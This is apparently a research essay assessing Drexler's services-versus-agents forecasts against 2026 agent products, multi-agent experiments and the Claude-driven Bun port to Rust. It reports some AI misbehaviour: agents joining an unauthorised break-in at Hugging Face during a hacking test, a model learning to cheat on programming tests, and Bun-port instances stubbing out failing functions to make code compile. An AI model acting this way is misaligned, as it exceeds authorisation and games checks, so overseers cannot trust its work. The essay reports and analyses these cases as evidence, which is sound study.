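| A bounded service or an agent | Barnett: a bounded service. Kokotajlo: for now, because of business strategy. | Companies sell agents. Most of the jobs they do still end. |
| Few base models | Both: yes. | Still few, though more than three companies make them. |
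| Many specialised descendants | Kokotajlo: only among smaller models. Barnett: pressure to specialise could produce them. | Common among small open models. The leading agent products still use general ones. |

Kokotajlo's forecasts were more accurate about the direction of change, most clearly on agents. He said companies were selling language models as services because of business strategy, not the models' nature, and the same companies then built agents on successors to those models. His prediction about specialised descendants has also held up at the top of the market. He has since made the underlying worry more concrete, saying in an interview that if one to five companies each had one to three of the smartest AIs, in a million copies, "basically 10 minds" would be deciding almost everything.

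The row on memories does not favour either forecast. In the debate it was counted as evidence for the unified picture, but Drexler had also expected developers to pool experience and train systems centrally. Section 16 of his report would lead one to expect upgrades that reach every copy at once. Such upgrades may still be dangerous for the reasons Kokotajlo gave.

When an agent product splits a job among subagents, they often all run the same model. Barnett's comparison with human assistants anticipated this division of roles quite well. But Drexler's claim about modularity concerned systems with different competences, and copies of one model in different roles are weak evidence for it.

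Neither man had much evidence about factions in 2023. Better evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had authorised them to work together, so Barnett could no longer say that such coordination was only speculation. But about 500 agents did not take part, so it is hard to describe the whole group as a single entity with one will.

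Barnett's claim about bounded work has held up better than his claim about services. People can still use a model for one job and then stop, but they now have less reason to assume that the model will stay within the limits of the job while it is running.

### Compared with whom?

A commenter told Barnett that comparing a forecaster with other forecasters or methods is more useful than listing hits and misses, especially for a prediction as easy as "we're still using deep learning". Barnett agreed, and added that the bigger problem may be how rarely people make predictions clear enough to score.

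The table has the same weakness. Kokotajlo picked most of the criteria in 2023, when he already knew what GPT-4 was like, so they favour features the services model got wrong. Drexler might have included whether AI systems learn in separate training runs or while in use, and whether customers buy results or autonomy.

Among the people who published forecasts before agents became products, Rohin Shah probably has the best record on these questions. He expected integrated systems, possibly without long-term goals of their own, to displace modular ones. That describes most of today's products better than Drexler's components or Yudkowsky's plotting machine. Gwern predicted the commercial pull towards agents better than Shah did, but he also expected agents to learn by choosing their own data, and the first very capable language models did not learn that way. Yudkowsky's scenario is hard to score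 because its distinctive part comes at the end. Its opening, with an opaque system inside a competitive laboratory, now looks like a good description, but several less alarming scenarios begin the same way.

Drexler made at least one forecast with a date. According to Kokotajlo, who gave him significant credit for it, he had for many years expected a singularity in 2026, roughly the point at which technology advances too fast for people to keep up. As of October 2026, AI is advancing very quickly, but people are still directing the work. The forecast looks too early, though it was closer than many people would have guessed in 2019.

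### Automated AI research

Drexler expected AI to improve as people automated research tasks one at a time, rather than through a machine that rewrites itself. This part of his forecast is now easier to test because two leading developers have published figures on their own research.

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

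The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security (September 2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that over half of the company's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

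Section 24 of Drexler's report separates taking part in AI research from guiding and monitoring it. He argued that people could guide and monitor the research from outside its central loop without slowing it down. OpenAI's statement that "people still set our research priorities" describes guidance. But a researcher who steps in to rescue a task is taking part in the research, so people are still in the central loop. On the longer tasks, they step in more often than not.

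The figures also do not measure how much the loop has sped up research. The feedback that Drexler described, and that Cunningham and others took up in a September 2026 paper, depends on how much faster the whole process becomes. If the 26 per cent of the work that Claude leads had taken 26 per cent of the time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would take 74 per cent as long as before and go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, since supervision takes time and some of the work may matter little.

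In 2023, Barnett thought at least some of this counted in Drexler's favour. He expected AI systems to assist researchers while people gradually became an obsolete part of the process, and he contrasted this with Yudkowsky's story of a single network changing itself during training. Sam Altman similarly forecast that year that AI would help with more and more of the "improvement loop" but that people would drive it "for a long time".

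Kokotajlo told Barnett not to credit Drexler on this point. He said everyone agreed that AI would begin by assisting researchers, and that the transition to AI systems making all the improvements themselves would be gradual. He was right that the first stage does not show which of the two forecasts is correct. Another commenter made a more testable prediction, that AI would do nearly all of the work within two years of doing a significant part of it. If 26 per cent counts as significant, that prediction can be checked in 2028.

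For now, both pictures are partly right. The research is organised much as Drexler described. People set the priorities, many systems work on separate tasks, and developers train and release a new model, leaving the old one unchanged. But Drexler argued in section 10 of the report that diverse, specialised tools could do this work, and the companies are mostly using general agents. A general agent that can run an experiment, write up the result and start on another would need fewer changes than a collection of specialised tools to become the self-directed researcher that Drexler's critics feared.

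In his abstract, Drexler denies that agents are "a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves". According to the companies' own figures, agents now account for some of the progress in AI research. It is harder to establish whether they are necessary, because no leading developer seems to have tried to get the same results with specialised tools alone.

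## How Drexler reads the rise of agents

Drexler has returned to his report several times since the rise of large language models, and he thinks it has held up well. In his first reassessment, in 2023 after the release of GPT-4, he summarised most of the report's sections and noted what language models had changed in each. He concluded that his abstract model of AI development fitted reality "quite well", even though the technology was far from anything he had anticipated.

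Drexler conceded more in the notes than that verdict suggests. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single kind of model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In section 13 of the report he had argued that packing many functions into one agent would hide their complexity without removing it. He now wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He still saw no compelling value in unified agents, but they looked easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them.

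Drexler kept his overall view by arguing that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can turn a general model into a medical assistant with some further training, or just with instructions. That is true, but it reverses his 2019 account, in which general ability came from combining many narrow services. The reversal doesn't undermine his separate claim that people mostly want AI to do bounded tasks.

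One of the notes has held up poorly. Drexler thought there was less reason to worry about training agents through extensive reinforcement learning, because language models had learned a great deal about the world from text, with little or no practice at acting in it. Within about two years, developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models on long sequences of actions. Drexler also wrote that learning focused on particular tasks seemed less hazardous than acquiring general skills by reinforcement. Current practice falls between the two, since models get their general knowledge from text and then practise on a very large number of tasks.

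In 2023, Drexler wrote that language models could readily act out the worst behaviour people feared from agents, and that competition among AI systems could favour agent-like tendencies over time. But he knew of "no persuasive argument" that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than the alternatives. He attributed their appeal to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights.

Some readers thought he had left out the main reason, that such agents are useful to their owners. One argued that in a conflict, a single system that sees the whole situation and decides at once would react faster than an organisation of separate systems, so defenders would need unitary agents too. Another reader doubted that any military would accept a weapon that kept modifying itself, because it might change after the military had tested it. The first reader replied that the advantage came from speed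 and a unified view, and didn't require self-modification.

Another objection was that even if services did everything the productive economy needs, someone who wants to be richer would still value an agent that earns money without supervision. This seems right, and it shows that "no compelling value" is ambiguous, because an open-ended agent could add nothing that society needs and still be worth a lot to its owner.

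### Knowledge with a core and branches

By June 2025 several companies were selling agents, and Drexler gave his fullest account of them in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) begins by describing knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialised fields, each with its own core and branches.

A cardiologist, for example, needs the ordinary language and arithmetic that everyone shares, then the physiology that all doctors share, then knowledge of the heart, and perhaps the details of one kind of rhythm disorder. Because each branch of knowledge divides again, the total grows steeply with depth. A single model holding all of it would have to be enormous, and training costs rise faster than size. Drexler concludes that it makes more sense for a general model to interpret the request and pass the detailed parts to specialized models.

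In Drexler's account, large models therefore remain important as coordinators. They interpret the request, track the context and select tasks to delegate, while smaller models supply depth and do most of the work. He calls generality itself a specialised role, like that of a prime contractor that builds an aircraft from other firms' parts.

Drexler thinks the word "agentic" obscures what is happening in agent products. In his view, the important change is that AI systems can now coordinate, by calling tools, sending work to specialists and managing a sequence of steps, and agency itself matters much less.

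Drexler's reading fits a product that searches the web, runs a program and has another model check the result. It fits less well when one general model spends an hour fixing a piece of software. The model uses tools, but much of its value comes from persisting with the problem, reading error messages and changing its approach. It also supplies the specialist knowledge itself, so the work involves little of the coordination that Drexler's economic argument requires.

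Drexler acknowledges the risk that a model good at directing others could command enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. Ngo raised a similar problem in 2019, arguing that the overseer would be the hardest service to keep bounded. Drexler replies that a coordinator mainly needs to know what to ask. Developers could filter its training data to limit what it knows and give it selective access to everything else. This might work, but the models that now coordinate well learned from very broad data, and Drexler does not show how much of it could be filtered out before they got worse at coordinating.

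### The cost arithmetic

The economic case rests on how training costs grow. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computing cost C is roughly proportional to the number of parameters N multiplied by the number of tokens D. To get the best performance for a given amount of computation, developers should increase the text in proportion to the model. This gives

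C ∝ N × D, with D ∝ N, so C ∝ N².

A model one-tenth the size therefore costs one-hundredth as much to train. Drexler calculates that the budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each or 10,000 with 5 billion each. In general, if each model is 1/k the size, the same budget trains k² of them, with k times as many parameters in total. He infers that the specialists together could hold 10 to 100 times as much information as the single large model.

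The same formula gives the amount of text they need. The table uses an illustrative figure of 10 trillion training tokens for the largest model. Every row has the same training cost.

| Number of models | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Tokens for each | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
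| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion |

Each specialist learns from less text than the large model, but the group as a whole needs 10 or 100 times as much. The extra capacity is useful only if there is new material to learn.

For most subjects there probably isn't enough text. If cardiologists had published two million papers of 10,000 tokens each, that would come to 20 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of what a model with 50 billion parameters would need in this example. Hospital records and scans could add a lot, if hospitals agreed to share them. The rest would have to be synthetic text or the same general text that all the other specialist models would learn from.

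It would be hard to avoid this overlap in any case. A cardiology model has to understand English, follow instructions and do arithmetic, and so does a model for tax law. If this shared core takes up c parameters in every specialist, the parameters left for distinct knowledge number about

k²(N/k − c) = kN − k²c.

This expression is largest when each specialist is twice the size of the core. If the core needs 5 billion parameters, the best choice is 2,500 models of 10 billion, and the parameters left for specialist knowledge total 25 times the large model's parameter count. If the core needs 25 billion, the best choice is 100 models of 50 billion, and the total falls to five times the large model's count. In both cases, models of 5 billion parameters would have no room for specialist knowledge. Real networks do not divide their parameters so neatly, but the calculation shows that Drexler's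 larger figure depends on the shared core being very small.

Small models can also perform better than the formula implies. Drexler cites Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as surprisingly strong at mathematics and programming. Developers often get such results by training a small model on far more text than the formula prescribes, which raises the cost. If every model with 5 billion parameters were trained on the full 10 trillion tokens, each would cost one-hundredth as much as the large model instead of one ten-thousandth. The budget would then buy only 100 of them, with 500 billion parameters in total, and the gain in capacity would disappear.

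The calculation also allocates the whole budget to specialists, although Drexler wants to keep a large general model to coordinate them. Half the budget would still be enough for a general model with about 354 billion parameters, and the other half would be enough for 50 specialists of 50 billion each. If good specialists are possible, the general model does not have to shrink much to accommodate them.

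Drexler's case for lower running costs is stronger. He estimates that the smaller models would do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar, which follows fairly directly from their size and doesn't depend on how much distinct knowledge they hold. But, as Barnett had pointed out, a company can get those savings by compressing a general model, so the savings are no particular reason to train specialists from the start.

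### Who would build the specialists

Drexler accepts that results have been limited so far, and he blames the human work involved rather than computing. Someone has to decide where a specialist model would help, collect its data and judge its answers. The people with the expertise to do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and they rarely know how to train models. AI companies do, but they have concentrated on abilities they can judge themselves, above all programming. Spending money on a bigger general model has been easier for them than organising all these experts.

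He expected this obstacle to disappear as AI assistants guided experts through the work. Cardiologists would start by adapting an existing model and might later build one that combined scans with simulations of the heart's electrical activity. He thought updates to such models could eventually take days instead of months.

Starting from an existing model would remove much of the data problem, since the base already contains the shared core. But a hundred adapted copies of one model would mostly contain the same knowledge, so it would be a mistake to count all their parameters as separate capacity. The copies would take few resources to make and might be very useful, but they would be more like Barnett's foundation model with many descendants than like Drexler's 2019 components.

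His best examples are in research. Biomni, a Stanford system, uses a language model to direct 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Together they can do far more than the language model could alone, which supports his claim about coordination. But much of the collection consists of databases and ordinary programs, and only some of the packages contain trained models, so Biomni is weak evidence that many small models will replace a big one.

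Drexler also points out that the strongest systems for vision, speech and robot control are tiny compared with language models. He is right, and products do use them, but they are separate mostly because they handle different kinds of input and output. His economic argument depends on separate language models for different subjects, such as cardiology and contract law. Some exist, including ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. However, the leading products for coding and office work still rely mainly on general models, and sixteen months after the article, this is probably the best evidence against its forecast.

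The article says that orchestration was already spreading quickly through the industry, with computing costs halved in some cases. A footnote names companies and gives percentages. In it, Drexler discloses that the passage is Claude's summary of a report that OpenAI's Deep Research tool compiled from more than 100 sources, and that he had not checked it. He asks readers not to cite the details as facts and adds that Claude also wrote most of the disclosure.

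Drexler defends the footnote by arguing that noisy signals can be informative when they all point the same way. That works if the errors are independent. A search for examples of orchestration will tend to find them, often in announcements by companies that sell it, and the results would be much the same if orchestration were common but unimportant. His candour is welcome, but the survey should not count as evidence.

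In his last footnote, Drexler writes that he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs" when he wrote the report, which came out before GPT-2. He thinks the broader picture still holds, because any practical system that holds a civilisation's knowledge will have to reflect how that knowledge is organised. That may well be true, but it is a much looser claim than the one he made in 2019. A single large model could reflect that organisation internally and still be sold as either one system or many.

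If Drexler is right about small specialists, governments will find it harder to regulate AI by watching a few companies that train very large models. He expects dangerous abilities to be available without such models and limits on computing power to become less effective.

### A separate case for specialisation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent paper that reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent critic of relying on language models. The paper argues that the field should stop aiming at general intelligence, with the slogan that the AI that folds our proteins should not fold our laundry. It proposes judging AI by how quickly it can learn new and useful tasks.

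They first argue that even human intelligence is specialised, because evolution fitted it to the tasks that mattered for survival. They argue that specialisation should also win in machine learning because, under the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no single learning method is best for every possible problem. They add that training a model on several tasks can make it worse at each of them when the tasks compete for its capacity, an effect known as negative transfer. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which achieved large gains in predicting protein shapes because its developers designed it for that problem.

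The theorem supports this argument less than it seems to. It covers every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern, whereas the tasks people pay for have a lot in common. Nearly all office work requires language, for instance. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. The dispute is therefore about how much structure real tasks share, a question on which they report no new experiments.

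AlphaFold is good evidence for protein prediction, which has unusual inputs and a precise measure of success. The paper also counts models that send each input to a subset of their own parameters as a form of specialisation. But developers train each of these models as one system, and customers buy it as one. If internal specialisation counts, a general model's success could never be evidence against the thesis. In his own article, Drexler instead says that these models reduce computation by a constant factor but leave its quadratic growth in place.

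The paper also repeats LeCun's argument that language models are unreliable over long tasks because their errors accumulate. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 37 per cent after 1,000 steps. The formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected, but coding agents run tests and fix what fails, which is partly why they can finish long jobs.

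Like Drexler, Goldfeder and colleagues think engineers should combine specialists and design the coordination deliberately, but they disagree with him about language models. Drexler makes them the coordinators, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues prefer systems that learn to predict how the world behaves and plan with those predictions. Both approaches still begin with broad learning. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to acquire general knowledge from unlabelled data before they specialise, which is also how developers make foundation models. So although they argue against generality, they still give general training an important role.

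### The claim that events fit the framework

Drexler made his most direct claim to have been right in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of 27 articles written over two years. He had published it by 19 January 2026, when a newsletter discussed it. He writes that systems with many components now dominate, that orchestration has become central, and that "agentic" workflows organise work on tasks without autonomously pursuing goals. He says his framework "anticipated this direction" and that developments fit its logic.

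He gives little evidence for this. In a footnote, he cites a February 2024 statement by Berkeley AI researchers that the best results increasingly come from systems with several components, and otherwise refers to two of his own articles. The Berkeley statement predates almost all the agent products. It is also consistent with both modular models, which developers train separately for different tasks, and modular roles, where copies of one model do different jobs.

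In the overview, Drexler argues that agents need not have open-ended goals. Evolution shaped animals to survive, so people expect any intelligent thing to want to survive. Developers train AI models to do tasks well, and their own survival is not part of the objective. As in 2019, he accepts instrumental convergence for systems with unbounded goals but denies that high ability requires such goals.

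Drexler is probably right that survival has no special place in the training of today's models. But a model can acquire habits its developers did not intend, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it learned to cheat on programming tests. The overview lists such problems among the remaining risks and treats them as a matter for engineering and governance. It gives less space to selection after training, when companies keep the systems customers like and drop the rest. Drexler warned in 2023 that this sort of competition could produce agent-like tendencies, and his warning still seems sound.

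Jack Clark (2026) discusses the overview favorably in the newsletter issue *My agents are working. Are yours?* He credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells agents, so he has a commercial interest in that view.

In the same issue, Clark describes how he uses agents himself. He set several to read research papers while he went hiking, and Claude Cowork built a search system for his old newsletters in under an hour. These are bounded jobs, as Drexler would expect. But Clark also expects to be surrounded before long by systems "working increasingly of their own free will", for his ends and theirs. He is writing loosely, and perhaps for effect, but it is odd that he predicts this a few paragraphs before praising a framework meant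 to avoid it.

### Options or predictions

Owen Cotton-Barratt defends Drexler's work in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, but concedes that it is hard to use. He says that he has read it for more than a decade and loves it, but finds that it is abstract and dense and tends to leave some questions unaddressed. He thinks critics usually reject a simpler claim than the one Drexler is making. On his reading, Drexler describes what people *could* build so that they can make better choices, which is not quite a prediction of how they will build AI or advice on how they should. Agents are possible in this picture, but AI could transform the world without them.

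Drexler's own words support this reading. The overview says that the work "is not an exercise in prediction" and that predictions are for spectators.

Cotton-Barratt also lists subjects that Drexler mostly leaves to others. Two bear directly on agents: when people would want agents even if powerful alternatives existed, and what to make of very large models that only a few companies can afford. Gwern and Barnett had challenged the framework on these same two points, so its most sympathetic reader agrees that it barely addresses the strongest objections to it.

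A reader who had taken part in the 2019 discussion went further and said that Drexler ignored such questions even when people put them to him. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Drexler might think others were better placed to answer them, or find that they distracted from his main message. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but anyone who wants to use the framework as a strategy has to find the answers elsewhere.

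Other readers complained about the overview itself. One found it nearly unreadable and said it offered large metaphors where it should have explained how things work. Another objected to its statement that optimisation means minimising resource use, since many optimisation problems involve maximising something. Drexler was writing about bounded tasks with a budget, where wasting resources is a failure, but the statement is wrong in general. Some suspected that AI had written much of the text. Drexler had already said that Claude identified and summarised the core of the series, and that he then steered the revisions and edited the result. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the overview was a poor place for newcomers to start and changed his recommendation.

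Readers also disputed Drexler's record. One recalled that in 1995 Drexler had forecast molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of frozen people by 2026. Another answered that his 1986 book had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade. Cotton-Barratt said he wasn't asking anyone to defer to Drexler, and thought that being wrong by a factor of two on the 1995 dates would still be impressive. The 1995 forecasts are a good reason to distrust Drexler's dates, but they matter less for an argument about whether a certain kind of system is possible, which readers can check for themselves.

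### What would count against the framework

If the framework only describes options, the arrival of agents does not refute it, because people can choose a worse option, but the spread of orchestration does not confirm it either. In the overview, Drexler comes close to counting products that resemble his picture as evidence for it while dismissing those that don't, which would be inconsistent.

Drexler's claim about options could still be wrong. It would be hard to defend if capable teams repeatedly tried to run long, difficult projects as a series of bounded tasks and did much worse than a unified agent with the same budget, or if models trained only on bounded tasks kept developing aims that outlasted those tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The second result would suggest that open-ended goals come with high ability, whereas Drexler says they depend on design.

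The forecast in *Orchestrating Intelligence* is easier to test, and it could be wrong even if the claim about options is true. If experts in medicine or materials science have good tools for training their own models and still prefer the largest general one, the cost of organising experts was not what held specialist models back. A direct comparison would give one team enough computing power to train a large general model, and another team the same amount to train a smaller coordinator and a set of specialist models. Both systems would do the same work, including tasks that cross several fields, and the comparison would count the cost of collecting data as well as training.

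## Whether agent products are built as orchestrated services

Nobody appears to have run that comparison. Commercial products are weaker evidence, but they show how developers divide up work when they have customers to satisfy, and Anthropic has described in some detail how its own agents work.

### How an agent product runs

An agent product consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it that developers call a harness. The model can only produce text. To open a file or run a test, it writes a request in a fixed format. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. This repeats until the job ends.

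Anthropic divides Claude Code's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together. If a user asks for a "like" button on a web page, Claude reads the existing code, adds the button, runs the tests and returns the edited code.

In this simple case the model also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more information. The harness can impose firmer limits. Developers who build on the same loop can control Claude's tools and permissions, cap its spending and number of rounds, or make it pause for a person's approval, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*.

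Shah defined a service as delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. A harness can enforce the limits on resources and time whatever the model does. The limit on the result is weaker because it depends on how the user words the request and how the model interprets it.

The harness also contributes to the agent's competence. *Building effective agents* reports that Anthropic's engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall instructions when building an agent to repair software. The model kept getting file locations wrong after moving to another folder, so they changed the tool to require the full path every time, and the mistakes stopped. This supports Drexler's view that useful systems combine many parts, although most of these parts are conventional software.

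### Who decides the next step

Anthropic distinguishes between workflows and agents. In a workflow, a developer writes code that sets the order of the steps. For example, one model call might write an outline, a second check it against criteria, and a third write the document. In an agent, the model chooses the steps as it goes. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the steps. It also advises developers to use the simplest design that works, which is often a single model call.

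A workflow looks more like the services Drexler described, since people arrange the steps and each step ends. But the distinction has become less clear since late May 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released a preview of "dynamic workflows" for jobs too large for one conversation to coordinate. Claude writes a script that starts many subagents, which are further instances of the model that each do one part of the job. According to *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, a third-party guide, the script controls the loop and stores the intermediate results, while the Claude instance that wrote it receives only the final answer. The steps follow fixed code while the script runs, but a model wrote that code for this one job.

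Anthropic says in *A harness for every task* (2026) that it previously had to build custom harnesses itself to get the best performance in research and security analysis. Claude can now write one when a user needs it.

This is close to Drexler's service that makes services, but his version would have given the clinic a new system that could only translate. Claude's script instead gives temporary instructions to copies of a general model, and each copy keeps all its other abilities.

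### Separate roles filled by one model

Claude's Research feature shows how a product can have modular roles without many modular models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains that a lead agent plans the investigation, saves the plan and starts several subagents, which each search the web for their own part of the question and return their findings. The lead agent combines the findings and can start more subagents if something is missing. Another agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

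As of June 2025, the lead agent could not redirect its subagents while they were running, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. To the lead agent, a subagent therefore worked much like one of Drexler's services, receiving a task description and returning a result.

The lead agent had to learn to write those descriptions well. In early versions, for example, the instruction "research the semiconductor shortage" led one subagent to study the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. To limit resource use, the engineers added advisory rules to the model's prompt, under which a simple fact needed one agent making three to ten tool calls and only complex research needed more than ten subagents.

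In Anthropic's main test, the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4. Both are general-purpose models rather than specialists in searching or planning. The arrangement fits Drexler's expectation that work would be split into roles, and his critics' expectation that a few general models would fill them.

Using one model is also common in research prototypes. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) finds that most multi-agent systems use copies of the same model that differ only in their instructions, tools and place in the sequence. Mixing models gives a developer many more designs to try, because each role then needs a choice of model as well as a prompt and tools.

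The same paper proves that some of these systems are equivalent to a single agent. If each role can see the whole conversation so far, one model can play every role in turn by receiving the planner's instructions, then the programmer's, then the reviewer's. The transcript has exactly the same probability distribution as it would with separate copies of the model, provided that tools give the same results each time and the random choices match.

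The single conversation can also be cheaper. Suppose a job has ten steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. If a new instance handles each step and must read everything so far, the instances process 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, or 55,000 in total. If one conversation continues throughout, earlier calculations can be stored and only the 10,000 new tokens processed. In experiments on coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, single agents performed about as well as the workflows they imitated, at lower cost. The models were small and fairly old, mainly GPT-4o-mini, so the savings may not carry over to current products.

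The proof does not cover a workflow that withholds information from one of the roles. A reviewer that has not seen the author's reasoning cannot be influenced by it, so a single conversation containing that reasoning would not be equivalent. Anthropic reports a related effect in *Building effective agents*, where using one instance to answer users and another to screen for inappropriate requests tends to work better than having a single call do both. Dividing work into roles can therefore be meaningful even when the same model fills all of them, provided that the instances receive different information.

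### Porting Bun

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer, and he was tired of fixing the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors, but Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and he thought a small team would need a year to rewrite it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 dynamic workflows in Claude Code.

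Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. One workflow then determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he had Claude translate all 1,448.

For each task, one Claude instance wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first instance's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code that had compiled without errors but would free a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, and then free it again.

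The first full run went wrong after about two minutes. Several instances were working in the same folder, and they ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude add to the workflow a rule against those commands. He then divided the work among four copies of the project with 16 instances in each, so about 64 instances were running at the peak.

When he asked for all the parts to compile, some instances replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This met the literal request but would have left Bun broken. He told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. For tests that could use up the machine's memory, he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system enforce the limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several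 times.

The new version eventually passed the existing test suite, more than 60,000 tests on Linux, with none skipped or deleted. Bun puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of the original. After the merge, developers found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked before but no longer did.

| Feature of the port | Closer to | Why |
|---|---|---|
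| The task | Bounded service | The old program defined what the new one had to do, and tests showed when it did it. |
| Writing and reviewing | Bounded service | Separate instances had separate jobs and saw different information. |
| Supervision | Bounded service | One engineer watched the work, corrected the workflows and decided when to merge. |
| The model | Integrated agent | Copies of one general-purpose model could fill all the roles. |
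| Design of the workflows | Mixed | Sumner described the steps, and Claude wrote and revised the scripts. |
| Limits on actions | Mixed | The operating system enforced some limits, while others depended on Claude following instructions. |

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using an unreleased model, so he had reasons to present the project well. Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version. The estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is harder to check.

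The project was also unusually easy to divide. Most files could be translated separately, the old code showed what the new code should do, and the test suite did not depend on the language Bun was written in. A team inventing a new product would have none of these advantages. For this kind of job, though, division saved a great deal of time. If all 64 instances were busy throughout, one instance working at the same rate would have needed 704 days.

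The port is good evidence for Drexler's claim that people can organise a large project as many bounded tasks, with a person in charge. It does not support his claim that the parts would have different competences, because any of the reviewers could have written the code, planned the port or translated the documentation into French.

### Experiments with equal budgets

Sumner did not try the same job with one agent, so the Bun example cannot show how much dividing the work contributed. Anthropic made that comparison for its Research feature. On its internal test, Opus 4 leading a team of Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 working alone. When asked to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and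 failed.

But the team also used more computation. Anthropic says that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. That can still be an advantage, because a single agent may run out of room to keep what it has read, but it doesn't show whether a team would do better than a single agent with the same number of tokens.

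Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that it usually would not. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything one agent can see, and M a message that summarises C for another agent. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C could always write the summary itself and answer from that, so it can do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

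Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving one agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent across the models and question sets, and the best type of team, in which two agents debated, averaged 38.0 per cent. A single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. There, debate did better, by 37.0 per cent to 29.0, but the models could hardly reason with so few tokens. Tran and Kiela also found that Gemini models did not follow the token limits reliably, which can make teams look better than they are.

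The inequality assumes that the agent makes perfect use of all the information it has. Real models overlook things in long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this gets bad enough. The argument also assumes that the available material is fixed. In Anthropic's Research feature, subagents find new material, so their messages can contain information the lead agent has never seen. This is probably why the result holds for puzzles but applies less to research.

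### Which tasks divide well

In the widest comparison so far, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They compared one single-agent design with four team designs, across 260 configurations in total. They gave every design the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget.

The table compares the single agent with two of the team designs. In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their answers. In the orchestrated design, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. The changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.

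| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Independent agents | Orchestrated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
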